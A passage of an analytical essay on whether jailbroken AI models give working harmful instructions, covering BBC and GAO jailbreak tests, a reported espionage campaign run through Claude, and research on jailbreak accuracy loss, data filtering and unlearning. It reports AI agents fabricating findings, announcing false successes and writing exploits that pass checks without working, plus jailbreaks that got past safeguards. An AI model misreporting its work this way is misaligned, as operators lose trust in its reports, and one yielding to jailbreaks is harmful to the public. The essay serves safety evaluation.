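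Some errors may not be visible in the text, because written instructions leave out much of what an experienced worker does by habit, and both the writer and the expert reader may miss the omission. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a fine Swiss watch and asked whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take one apart and put it together again. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work can reveal what is missing.

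*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues instead that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that hands-on knowledge can't be put into words. RAND's researchers questioned Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about biological weapons development and judged that the models gave accurate instructions. This verdict is more worrying than Batalis's, and it concerns models older than oss-120b.

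The RAND finding also rests on judgments of text, so it has the same weakness as any other report of accuracy. To support the argument that words can be enough, the RAND paper describes a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed, but it is weaker evidence of how often, because people who try and fail rarely become case studies.

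## Explosives instructions tested by the BBC and US investigators

In December 2026, the BBC reported that its journalists had jailbroken several chatbots, and that licensed explosives specialists had built a device from the chatbots' instructions and detonated it at a controlled site. The instructions came from versions of Elon Musk's Grok and Google's Gemini. Faisal (2026), in *BBC Investigation*, adds that the reporters obtained the instructions in April, using publicly available jailbreaks, and that the device was a pipe bomb.

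According to bdnews24.com's *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026), Gareth Collett, a brigadier who once led bomb disposal in the British Army, called the instructions credible for a viable device. Bomb disposal officers have an advantage over many expert graders because they examine devices that amateurs have built, including ones that failed.

Four months after the first test, the BBC tried the same jailbreaks again, and most of the models refused. In October, FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, used similar public techniques and got bomb-making information from many models, again including versions of Grok and Gemini. Edward Yee of FAR.AI told the BBC that the models had answered in "quite extensive detail".

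Detailed instructions can still be wrong, and bdnews24.com does not mention anyone building a second device from the October answers. Those answers may well have been as good as the April ones, since newer models tend to know more, but that is a guess.

Google replied that the Gemini model in the first test is no longer available, that its latest updates block known jailbreaks, and that it supports standards for advanced AI. In bdnews24.com's account, Google did not dispute that the instructions worked. Withdrawing the model does not make its successor any less accurate. The makers of Grok did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment.

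### What a detonation settles

Building a device tests the whole procedure, including whether the steps fit together, which was Batalis's main doubt about the jailbroken biology answers. Someone who only reads the instructions has to judge that without a test, and building may also reveal an error that every reader missed.

Because the device detonated, the instructions must have been good enough for someone with the specialists' skills. A failure would have been harder to interpret, since a false instruction, a faulty part or a builder's mistake could have caused it, and the specialists would have needed to investigate before blaming the chatbot.

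A working device shows only that any errors in the instructions were harmless or that the builder corrected them. It doesn't show how reliable the instructions are, because a procedure that works half the time can still succeed on the first attempt.

### What one device leaves open

Two companies' chatbots gave instructions, but the accounts of the test describe a single device. According to the headline of Cawley's article, the experts proved that the tips from both chatbots worked, but one device can't easily show that. If the experts followed one chatbot's answer, they didn't test the other, and if they combined the two, the result doesn't show that either would have worked alone.

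Even the number of builders varies between reports. bdnews24.com refers to specialists, while *AI Chatbots Gave BBC Bomb-Making Instructions* (2026) mentions one licensed expert.

The number of answers the reporters collected and how they chose what to build also matter. Suppose only 5% of jailbroken answers about such devices would work. If the BBC had picked one at random, a successful detonation would have been unlikely. But if it had collected 20 answers and the specialists could recognise a working one, they would have had a 64% chance of finding one (1 − 0.95²⁰). bdnews24.com does not give the number of answers or explain the choice.

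Choosing the most promising answer is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a chatbot can give working instructions at all.

A specialist following written instructions makes many small decisions that the text does not cover. They may clarify a vague step, replace an unsuitable part or do things in a safer order, perhaps without noticing. A specialist's success is therefore weak evidence that the instructions are sound.

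Small gaps in instructions can greatly affect who succeeds. As a hypothetical example, suppose a set of instructions leaves five necessary decisions to the reader. A specialist who gets each one right 99% of the time has a 95% chance of getting all five right, while a novice who gets each one right 80% of the time has a 33% chance.

Specialists could reduce this problem by following the text literally and recording every decision it left to them. A second specialist could then judge which of those decisions a beginner would probably get wrong. This would be a poor substitute for watching beginners, but letting untrained people build live explosives would be irresponsible.

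Instructions can be correct and still add little to what a search engine would find. Pipe bombs are among the simpler homemade explosive devices, and descriptions of them circulated long before chatbots, so a model may have been able to repeat a common set of instructions without working anything out. This could also explain how a jailbroken answer passed a physical test when even the best model on VENOM's explosives questions, which cover a much wider field, was reliably right on only 70% of them.

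*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, treats uplift in technical skill as one way that AI could increase the risk of bomb plots. The BBC's detonation doesn't measure uplift, because the test had no comparison in which someone looked for instructions without a chatbot and the specialists built from those as well.

### The Government Accountability Office's test

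The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran a broader test the same spring at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, but with a weaker check on whether the answers would work. It published its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in November.

The investigators chose the four most used AI platforms at the time: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, such as by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got around them with common jailbreaks, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO does not disclose which platform wrote which plan.

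GAO calls the plans viable and says it verified them through research, surveillance and expert interviews. The investigators also asked experts which parts they could safely check. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) identifies one person they consulted as the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad.

Someone did check the plans, but none of those methods involves building a bomb or carrying out an attack. GAO's evidence on the explosives is the same kind as Collett's opinion, except that a detonation followed Collett's.

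Other parts of a plan are easier to verify. The chatbots suggested targets and sometimes exact dates. Models do fabricate such details, so it is useful for an investigator to visit the building or look up the event. But a confirmed address doesn't show whether the instructions for the device are right, and an attacker who discovered a wrong date could choose another.

Advice on avoiding the police is harder to test than a bomb. According to ABC News, both bombing plans included such advice, and GAO concluded that at least one platform gave enough information to help an attacker escape detection and produce a very large device. An expert can find the advice plausible, but whether it would work depends on what the police notice. *AI and Bomb Plots* finds that law enforcement foils a large share of bomb plots, so bad advice on avoiding detection could cause an attack to fail even if the technical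 instructions were perfect.

GAO tested each platform once. Even if all four plans would have worked, such plans could still fail often. If only half of them work in general, the investigators had a one in 16 chance of getting four that worked. Each test also lasted up to 12 hours, and the investigators could keep asking during that time, so the result better reflects what a persistent user can get than how often an individual answer is right.

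### The companies' objections to the GAO test

According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the four developers accepted that people can extract dangerous information from their products, but objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that the investigators had used a paid American account, a type it considers lower risk and moderates under different rules.

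The developers also told GAO that they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, describes most of their responses as assurances that they are continuing to refine their platforms. Raw Story reports no objection that the plans would have failed.

The lack of a control group is a serious objection to any claim about uplift. GAO writes that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Nobody did the same task by other means, so the weeks or months are an estimate. I find it plausible that a chatbot saves a lot of time here, since these models are good at gathering and ordering scattered material. The size of the saving is unknown, and it matters because extremists already consult chatbots about explosives,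 as DW reports.

However, neither the objection nor SpaceXAI's point about the account bears on whether Grok's answer was correct, though the latter might explain why Grok answered.

### From one working answer to a rate

The BBC's result refutes the claim that jailbroken instructions for weapons are always wrong, and the slightly weaker claim that they may look right to experts but always fail in practice. One working device is enough to refute both, even if the specialists chose the best of many answers, provided they did not repair anything essential.

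One success neither refutes nor supports the claim that such answers are usually wrong, because it could have happened whether nearly all of them work or very few do. The device was also fairly simple, whereas Batalis's doubts concerned long biological procedures, so the two findings don't conflict.

Estimating a rate would require a random sample of answers, including the dull and obviously poor ones. Building all of them would be expensive and dangerous, but specialists could read the whole sample and build only some of the answers they passed and some of those they rejected. The estimate would then be

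share that work = (share passed × share of passed answers that work) + (share rejected × share of rejected answers that work)

Suppose the specialists read 100 answers and pass 60. They build ten from each group, and eight of the passed answers work but only one of the rejected ones. The estimated share of answers that work is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%. With so few builds, this estimate could easily be wrong by nearly 20 percentage points either way, and it would apply only to that kind of device, those models and builders of that skill level.

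## Fabricated results in AI-assisted hacking

Many technical errors matter less in hacking than in chemistry, because a hacker can usually test a chatbot's answer by running it, without the danger or delay of building an explosive device. But AI systems now carry out attacks as well as explain them, and they report the results to their operators. If a report is false, the operator may act on an intrusion that never happened.

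### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run programs and act on the results, and got past the model's refusal training by misrepresenting the purpose of the work.

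The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The overstated discoveries are harder to catch than the bad login details, which fail on the first attempt to log in. The information is real, so someone has to find out that it was already public.

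The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* describes the login details as made up. Anthropic's full report is less specific, so some of the details may have been real but out of date.

The fabrications slowed the attackers, because they had to check every result Claude reported. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. It does not say how many results were false or how much time the attackers lost, and it does not attribute any failed intrusion to the fabrications. The success rate was low, with a handful of intrusions from 30 targets, but good defences could explain that as well as fabrication could.

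Checking for fabricated results may have taken the human operator little time, if Anthropic's figures for the operator's work include it. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. Claude also tested stolen login details itself, which would have exposed some of the invalid ones before a person saw them.

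Claude kept written records of the campaign, which the operators used to resume work and hand it over to one another. If nobody caught it early, an invented finding in those records could have misled someone days later, although Anthropic does not report that this happened.

### What outside researchers disputed

Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic's report made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another security specialist, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other organisations recognise the same attackers. The Stack reports similar complaints.

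Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. Anthropic did not explain how it had linked the hackers to the Chinese government, and the Chinese embassy in the United States denied involvement.

These objections mostly concern how autonomous the attack was, who ran it and why Anthropic publicised it. Anthropic had little reason to falsely claim that Claude fabricated results, since that makes its product look less capable, so this part of its account is more believable than the 80% to 90% figure. But it rests on the same unpublished records, and outsiders can't work out how often Claude fabricated something.

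The 80% to 90% figure is also a share of all the work done, successful or not, so hours spent pursuing a false lead would count towards it. It is therefore compatible with both a very effective system and one that wasted much of its effort.

### Why errors matter less when code can run

A faulty command usually fails within seconds, often with a message that describes the error. An agent, a model that acts through software tools and reads the results before choosing its next action, can use that message to correct itself. A chemist, by contrast, may discover only at the end of a long procedure that something went wrong, and may never learn which step caused the problem.

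Retrying can make up for a high error rate, unless the model lacks a necessary fact and fails the same way every time. A wrong first answer therefore protects much less against a hacker than against someone who must buy new materials after each failure.

*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One component repairs hallucinated commands. The system completed 84% of its attacks, compared with 49% and 19% for two other systems. It also had a better memory for earlier steps, so the higher completion rate can't be credited to the repairs alone.

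Attackers use such loops too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose agents automatically reworked its hacking tools when security products detected them. The agents were supposed to keep reworking the tools until they were no longer detected.

A loop like this needs a reliable signal of success. Many hacking tests provide one by planting a secret piece of text, called a flag, on the target computer. An agent that returns the right text has almost certainly broken in. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) notes that a client report, unlike a captured flag, is not self-verifying.

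*Agentic Security* (2026) opens with an example of an agent that tested some software and then confidently described files it had never opened in its report. The program had not crashed, so no error message prompted another try.

Even feedback that really comes from the target can mislead an agent if a defender has tampered with it. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) created a test in which the target's responses are sometimes deceptive, and they warn that one such response can change both the agent's next actions and its final report.

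### Malicious code that runs

BabyBLUE's sandbox evaluator ran code from jailbroken models, but Mei and colleagues did not publish separate results for it. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) report results for each stage of their test. They asked coding agents for malicious programs in three settings that differed in how much code the agent started with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which programs were harmful, and a separate agent then tried to run those.

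The table shows averages over six or seven models, including GPT-4.1, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each column gives a share of all requests, counting only answers that passed the previous column's test.

| Starting code | Agent complied | Judged harmful | No syntax errors | Ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| One file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Several files | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

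The harm judge alone would have put success rates at 58% to 74%, but at most about a third of the requests produced a program that ran. The judge also scored the one-file setting higher than the setting with no code, although the one-file setting produced far fewer working programs.

In about half of the one-file runs, the agent failed at least once to insert its code in the right place, and in about 11% it never recovered. A person with basic programming skills could often fix this clerical problem by hand, so the 4% does not mean that the models knew less about malware in that setting.

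The agents could run their own code and had up to 100 steps to finish a task, so these failures remained after they had a chance to correct themselves. With no starting code, DeepSeek-R1 produced a runnable harmful program for 42% of requests and o1 for 10%, mainly because o1 refused much more often.

"Ran" means that the program started, finished and reported no error. Saha and colleagues did not check whether it did what was requested, so a program that did nothing could pass. Malicious software that needs a network connection or a real victim, however, might fail in a closed test environment and work elsewhere. The true share of working programs could therefore be higher or lower than the figure in the last column.

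*MalGEN* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. In 2024, GPT-3.5 wrote 400 variants of malicious programs, of which 211 (53%) compiled into working software.

### Exploits that ran without working

Checking whether a program did its job requires a more specific test. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The exploits targeted 20 known flaws whose locations in the code were on record, and the models got up to ten rounds of feedback on each attempt. This was ordinary security research without jailbreaks.

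In 116 of 338 runs, the exploit ran and reported success. Gezgin and colleagues traced which parts of the software each exploit had used and found that only 65 of the 116 had reached the flawed code, so 44% of the reported successes were false. Some of the other 65 may also have failed, since a program can reach the flawed code without exploiting it.

Some of the false exploits contained the expected result in their code. Others included their own imitation of the flaw and attacked that instead of the real software. At least one printed a success message even when its own test had failed. A reader who saw only the output would have thought they all worked.

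These failures illustrate how a model that keeps revising its code until it passes a test may pass without doing the job, and ten rounds give it ten chances to do so. Gezgin and colleagues also tried a stricter setup, in which the exploit had to reach a particular point in the software before the loop would accept it. The table combines the results for all three models, each tested on the same 20 flaws.

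| Setup | Announced successes, out of 60 | Reached the real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 52 | 22 |
| Stricter check | 31 | 21 |

The stricter setup removed most of the false successes and hardly changed the number of real ones. It also gave the models extra information about the software and allowed several runs per flaw, so the check was not the only difference.

### Agents that report false successes

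In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the problem that Anthropic had described. They ran three penetration-testing systems on 20 known software flaws, using both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and repeated every task three times. They then read the full record of each of the 360 runs.

The systems reported 132 successes, but only 69 were real. In the other 63 runs, they relied on unsupported evidence, wrongly decided that they had finished, or got the expected result by guessing or by an invalid route. Their reports implied a success rate of 37%, but the actual rate was 19%.

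False reports also limit what retrying can achieve. If an operator reruns such a system until it reports success, and every run has the average rates from this study, the first reported success would be false 48% of the time (63 / 132), however many runs came before it. An operator who could recognise false reports and keep going would have an 88% chance of a real success within ten runs (1 − 0.81¹⁰). That estimate is too optimistic for hard targets, because even the best combination of system and model solved only half of the tasks in three attempts.

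Somewhat newer models had the same weakness in a study of bug reports. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 96 true and 96 false reports of software bugs and asked them to demonstrate each bug or say that they could not. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. The researchers then used the same models in their own system, AnyPoC, where a second agent reruns each demonstration from scratch without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

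| System | False reports rejected, out of 96 | True bugs properly demonstrated, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 43 |
| AnyPoC with the same Claude model | 82 | 62 |
| Codex | 14 | 47 |
| AnyPoC with the same OpenAI model | 92 | 61 |

Claude Code produced a supposed demonstration for 92 of the 96 nonexistent bugs. Not all of these demonstrations were fabricated, since Zhao and colleagues also rejected ones that depended on unrealistic conditions. But neither agent was good at reporting that there was no bug to find.

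The comparison somewhat favours AnyPoC, because Zhao and colleagues drew half of the false reports from ones AnyPoC had already rejected. The other 48 came from public bug trackers. The two versions of AnyPoC rejected 40 and 47 of these, while the ordinary agents rejected 3 and 8. But AnyPoC's extra caution also led it to give up on 28 and 33 of the 96 true bugs, compared with 2 and 9 for the ordinary agents.

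AnyPoC's independent check was far more effective against invalid demonstrations than running Claude Code twice, which cost nearly the same. The two Claude Code runs together produced valid demonstrations for 56 of the 192 reports, compared with 62 for AnyPoC, but they left 132 reports with only invalid demonstrations, compared with 20 for AnyPoC.

Attackers could add a similar check to their own systems. With the Claude model, AnyPoC cost about $5 per report, roughly twice as much as Claude Code alone. A state-backed group could easily afford that, so fabricated results may not keep hindering attackers as they did in 2025.

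Nobody in these studies used a jailbreak, and the newest models in the two counts date from around the start of 2026, so current models may report false successes less often. Anthropic's September 2026 report suggests that such errors now do little to hold attackers back. It covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, most of which AI either carried out or coordinated. The method Anthropic described in November 2025 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals. In one case, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

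### Fake exploits that mislead defenders

Defenders study published exploits to learn what an attack looks like and write rules that detect it. In July 2025, h0wdy and hrbrmstr, two researchers at GreyNoise, a company that monitors malicious internet traffic, warned in *The PoC Pollution Problem* that AI-written fakes were undermining this work. They described programs that do not work but come with invented technical details and tidy documentation.

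A fake wastes the time of anyone who tries to make it run. It can also lead people to write detection rules based on its invented details, and those rules can miss the real attack or flag harmless traffic. If several fakes share the same invented detail, they can seem to confirm one another. The article warns about these faulty rules but does not identify an attack that got through because of one.

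Two examples are fake exploits that h0wdy came across within two days. Specialists at another company helped rule out the first, which could otherwise have taken a whole day. The second was in recorded network traffic, so somebody had already tried to use it. The security company that had analysed the real flaw confirmed that the attempt would have failed. h0wdy and hrbrmstr identify AI-written code mainly by its style, which is weak evidence of authorship because people write broken exploits too.

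After the disclosure of React2Shell, a severe flaw in widely used web software, Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* counted nearly 145 public exploits of varying quality and warned of a large number of fakes. It is unclear how many of them came from AI.

The fakes also fooled attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*, Amazon's cloud business saw many attackers trying public exploits that don't work in real conditions. Amazon concluded that they cared more about speed than about testing. This approach can make sense, because a failed attempt takes little time or effort and trying many exploits improves the odds that one will work. But it can backfire, since some of the fakes contained malicious code.

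Other AI-written exploits for the same flaw did work. SC Media reports that the security company Darktrace found an AI-generated script that had infected about 90 machines and used them to earn cryptocurrency. The attacker had made only about $5, but since the code worked on dozens of machines, the low return was due to a weak scheme rather than faulty instructions.

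## Whether the jailbreak or the model causes the errors

In several of the hacking studies, models falsely reported success without any jailbreak, so a jailbroken model's wrong answers may also come from its own lack of ability. An attacker who finds a better jailbreak can avoid errors caused by the original jailbreak, but would need a more capable model to avoid the rest.

To separate the two causes, researchers need answers to the same tasks with and without a jailbreak. A well-defended model won't answer a dangerous request without one, so they either use a refusal-free version of the model or ask harmless questions that the ordinary model will answer. If b is the share of answers that are right without a jailbreak and j is the share that are right with one, then

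total error = 1 − j = (1 − b) + (b − j)

The first bracket is the model's own error, and the second is the accuracy lost to the jailbreak. The sum works for a set of tasks but can't show whether the model or the jailbreak caused a single wrong answer. It also can't separate the two causes in the ten jailbroken answers Batalis read for NBC News, because the article has no matching set of answers from a version of oss-120b that doesn't refuse.

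### A weak model and a strong one

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for such a calculation. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave five Claude models harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, both without a jailbreak and under 28 jailbreaks. The weakest model was Haiku 4.5, and the strongest was Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, a setting that lets it reason at length before it answers.

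On questions about laboratory protocols, Haiku got 53.7% right without a jailbreak and an average of 37.5% with one. Its error rate was therefore 46.3% without a jailbreak, and jailbreaking added an average of 16.2 percentage points, for a total of 62.5%. Opus got 66.7% right either way, so its error rate was 33.3% and jailbreaking added nothing. The table divides the errors in the same way for all five tests, in percentage points.

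| Test | Haiku 4.5: own error | Haiku 4.5: lost to jailbreaks | Opus 4.6, maximum effort: own error | Opus 4.6, maximum effort: lost to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 46.3 | 16.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Virology | 52.1 | 15.2 | 28.1 | 4.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 35.4 | 25.5 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Facts related to biological weapons | 17.8 | 27.1 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| DNA cloning | 42.4 | 17.9 | 3.0 | 23.8 |
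| Average | 38.8 | 20.4 | 16.4 | 7.1 |

Most of the errors came from the models themselves. On average, jailbreaks accounted for 34% of Haiku's errors and 30% of Opus's. Opus, the stronger model, had fewer errors of both kinds, in roughly the same proportion.

However, the cloning test distorts this comparison. It accounts for two thirds of the accuracy Opus lost to jailbreaks, and its scores are consistent with a test of only 33 questions, each worth three points. Without it, jailbreaks would account for about 13% of Opus's errors and 36% of Haiku's.

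### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, introduced a name for this loss and measured it as a share of what the model could do before:

jailbreak tax = (b − j) / b

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks on models that had been made to refuse ordinary questions about mathematics and biology. The questions were harmless and had known answers, so nobody had to judge whether dangerous instructions were correct. In the worst case, a jailbreak reduced a model's accuracy on mathematics by 92%. Simply telling a model to disregard the instruction to refuse barely reduced its accuracy, so making the models refuse had not damaged their abilities.

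Nikolić and colleagues counted only the answers a model gave, so refusals did not lower j. They also found that the largest of three Llama 3.1 models lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones, which suggested the tax would persist as models improved.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite. The average relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model from 2025, on every test.

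The choice of jailbreaks may partly explain the disagreement. In the earlier study, the largest losses came from jailbreaks that could alter the question, and a model can't answer correctly if the important part is missing. All 28 jailbreaks in the later study left the question's content intact, so a capable model could still work out what it had to answer. When Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models, accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model had managed to read the question.

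Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on tests that relied on reasoning than on tests of recall. Zhu and colleagues ranked the tests by how much reasoning before answering improved the models' scores when they were not jailbroken. The improvement was about one percentage point on weapons-related facts and 25 points on graduate-level science. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the weapons-related facts and by 21.8% on the graduate-level science. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differed in length and subject.

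An attacker would not pick a jailbreak at random, so even 7.7% probably overstates the loss of accuracy for a skilled attacker. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The strongest got past them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced the three protected models' accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

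Many users would see larger losses than Zhu and colleagues reported, because the study asked each question in ten ways and used the results from whichever way scored best for a given jailbreak and test. An attacker could find the best way by practicing on harmless questions, but a casual user probably wouldn't.

Lucky guesses also make the damage look smaller than it is. On the four-option questions about weapons-related facts, Haiku's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. If it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, the share it could answer without guessing fell from 76% to 40%, a relative loss of 47%.

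### From multiple choice to a full procedure

These results are good evidence that a jailbroken model can still recall facts and choose between options, but writing a full procedure is harder.

Small losses add up when any wrong step ruins the result. If a jailbreak reduces the chance of getting each of ten steps right by 7.7%, the chance of a fully correct procedure falls by

1 − 0.923¹⁰ = 55%

With a 2% loss per step, roughly what the strongest jailbreak cost Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, it falls by 18%.

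The calculation treats each step as a separate question, which probably exaggerates the damage. If a jailbreak causes errors mainly by making the request hard to read, a model that understands the request may write all ten steps as well as it normally would. A model that misunderstands it will probably fail from the first step, and that failure should be easy to notice, like the incoherent answers that BabyBLUE rejected.

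In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a refusal-free version of Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks that were closer to a long procedure. The model could search the web and delegate work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, so its own error was 41.4 points. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, which added 23.4 points of error. On the multiple-choice tests, jailbreaks had reduced the score of the ordinary version by 8% to 15%.

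The refusal-free version had little reason to refuse, so refusals probably don't explain the drop. But there were only 30 tasks, and the loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak. The strongest jailbreak from the other tests did badly here, apparently because it interfered with the task instructions. Zhu and colleagues expect a real attacker would fix this. They also tried to make the agents hide their work from a monitor throughout the task, but the agents only partly did so. The 40% could therefore be too high or too low for a determined attacker.

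The multiple-choice results have a more basic limitation, which is that they come from harmless questions. A model's training may lead it to give misleading answers to dangerous questions but not to harmless ones. Harmless questions can therefore show that a jailbroken model still has its abilities, but not that it uses them when the request is harmful. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the losses carry over to harmful requests.

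### What models get wrong without a jailbreak

Questions asked without a jailbreak give the best evidence of the models' own limits. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort missed a third of the protocol questions and 28% of the virology questions. The older models that VENOM tested, also without a jailbreak, reliably answered only about half of its multiple-choice questions about crime.

Some of these errors may come from faults in the tests. Opus 4.5 and both settings of Opus 4.6 scored between 66.7% and 68.5% on the protocol questions, although the newest setting was far ahead on cloning and graduate-level science. The models may share a weakness in reading protocols, or some questions may be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so current error rates are probably lower.

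When the most capable models in these tests answer questions like these incorrectly, then, they would usually have made the same error without the jailbreak. On a simple, well-documented subject, a jailbroken model may answer nearly as well as it answers a permitted question of similar difficulty. This makes it less surprising that the BBC got working instructions from jailbroken chatbots.

### Knowledge that developers leave out or remove

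Part of the model's own error may be deliberate. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the text that a model learns from, so that a jailbreak has little to bring out. The sum then needs another term. If u is the accuracy of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text,

total error = (1 − u) + (u − b) + (b − j)

The middle bracket is the error the developer introduced by filtering. Suppose the unfiltered model answers 80% of questions correctly, the filtered model 30%, and the filtered model under a jailbreak 28%. The total error is 20 + 50 + 2 = 72%. A researcher with only the filtered model would attribute 70 of those points to the ordinary limits of the technology. A refusal-free version of that model would not correct the mistake, because it lacks the same knowledge.

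O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained such pairs of models. They removed documents related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training text under their stricter filter, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when the test did not let them compare the answer options. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities. They also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of the missing material.

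A model trained on filtered text may give false answers about the missing subject instead of replying that it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and asked the models common health questions. With the stricter of their two approaches, which removes individual words instead of whole documents, the answers were 10 to 20 times less likely to be correct, according to a model judge. Some answers repeated the same word over and over, but others were coherent and entirely false, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer.

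These models were small, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, but a harm judge could count fabrications like theirs as successes. Rathi and Radford also found that developers could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, so a model can both lack the knowledge and refuse to answer.

Search tools can undo some of the effect of filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. They point out that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model, although this is less true if the material is scattered or hard to follow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

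Outsiders rarely know how heavily a commercial model's training data was filtered. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Missing training data could therefore have contributed to the faults Batalis found in oss-120b's answers, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this.

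Developers could measure the built-in error directly if they had versions of a model with and without a subject's knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to keep that knowledge in a removable part of the model. The method takes a single training run and gives results close to those of filtering the training data. A developer could run the same tasks with the part attached and detached, then compare the errors.

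Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training, but often only hides it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated an unlearned model's internal activity and restored its accuracy on biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which a little retraining recovered over 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

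Those attacks require access to the model's internals, which someone using a jailbreak through a chat window doesn't have, so unlearning may still cause errors in the answers they get. It can also cause unwanted errors. The survey describes unlearned models that gave worse answers to harmless questions containing words from the forgotten subject, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that some methods produce nonsense instead of cleanly removing an ability.

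O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach models false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite documents on biological threats, one version with errors that a layperson would miss and another with radical changes, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the real subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well on the test, and that the documents contradicted one another too much to create a coherent false belief.

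### False answers as a defence

A developer can also leave the model's knowledge alone and make the system lie. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built a defence called ProAct that answers some harmful requests with text that looks like a successful jailbreak but has no harmful content. It works as follows:

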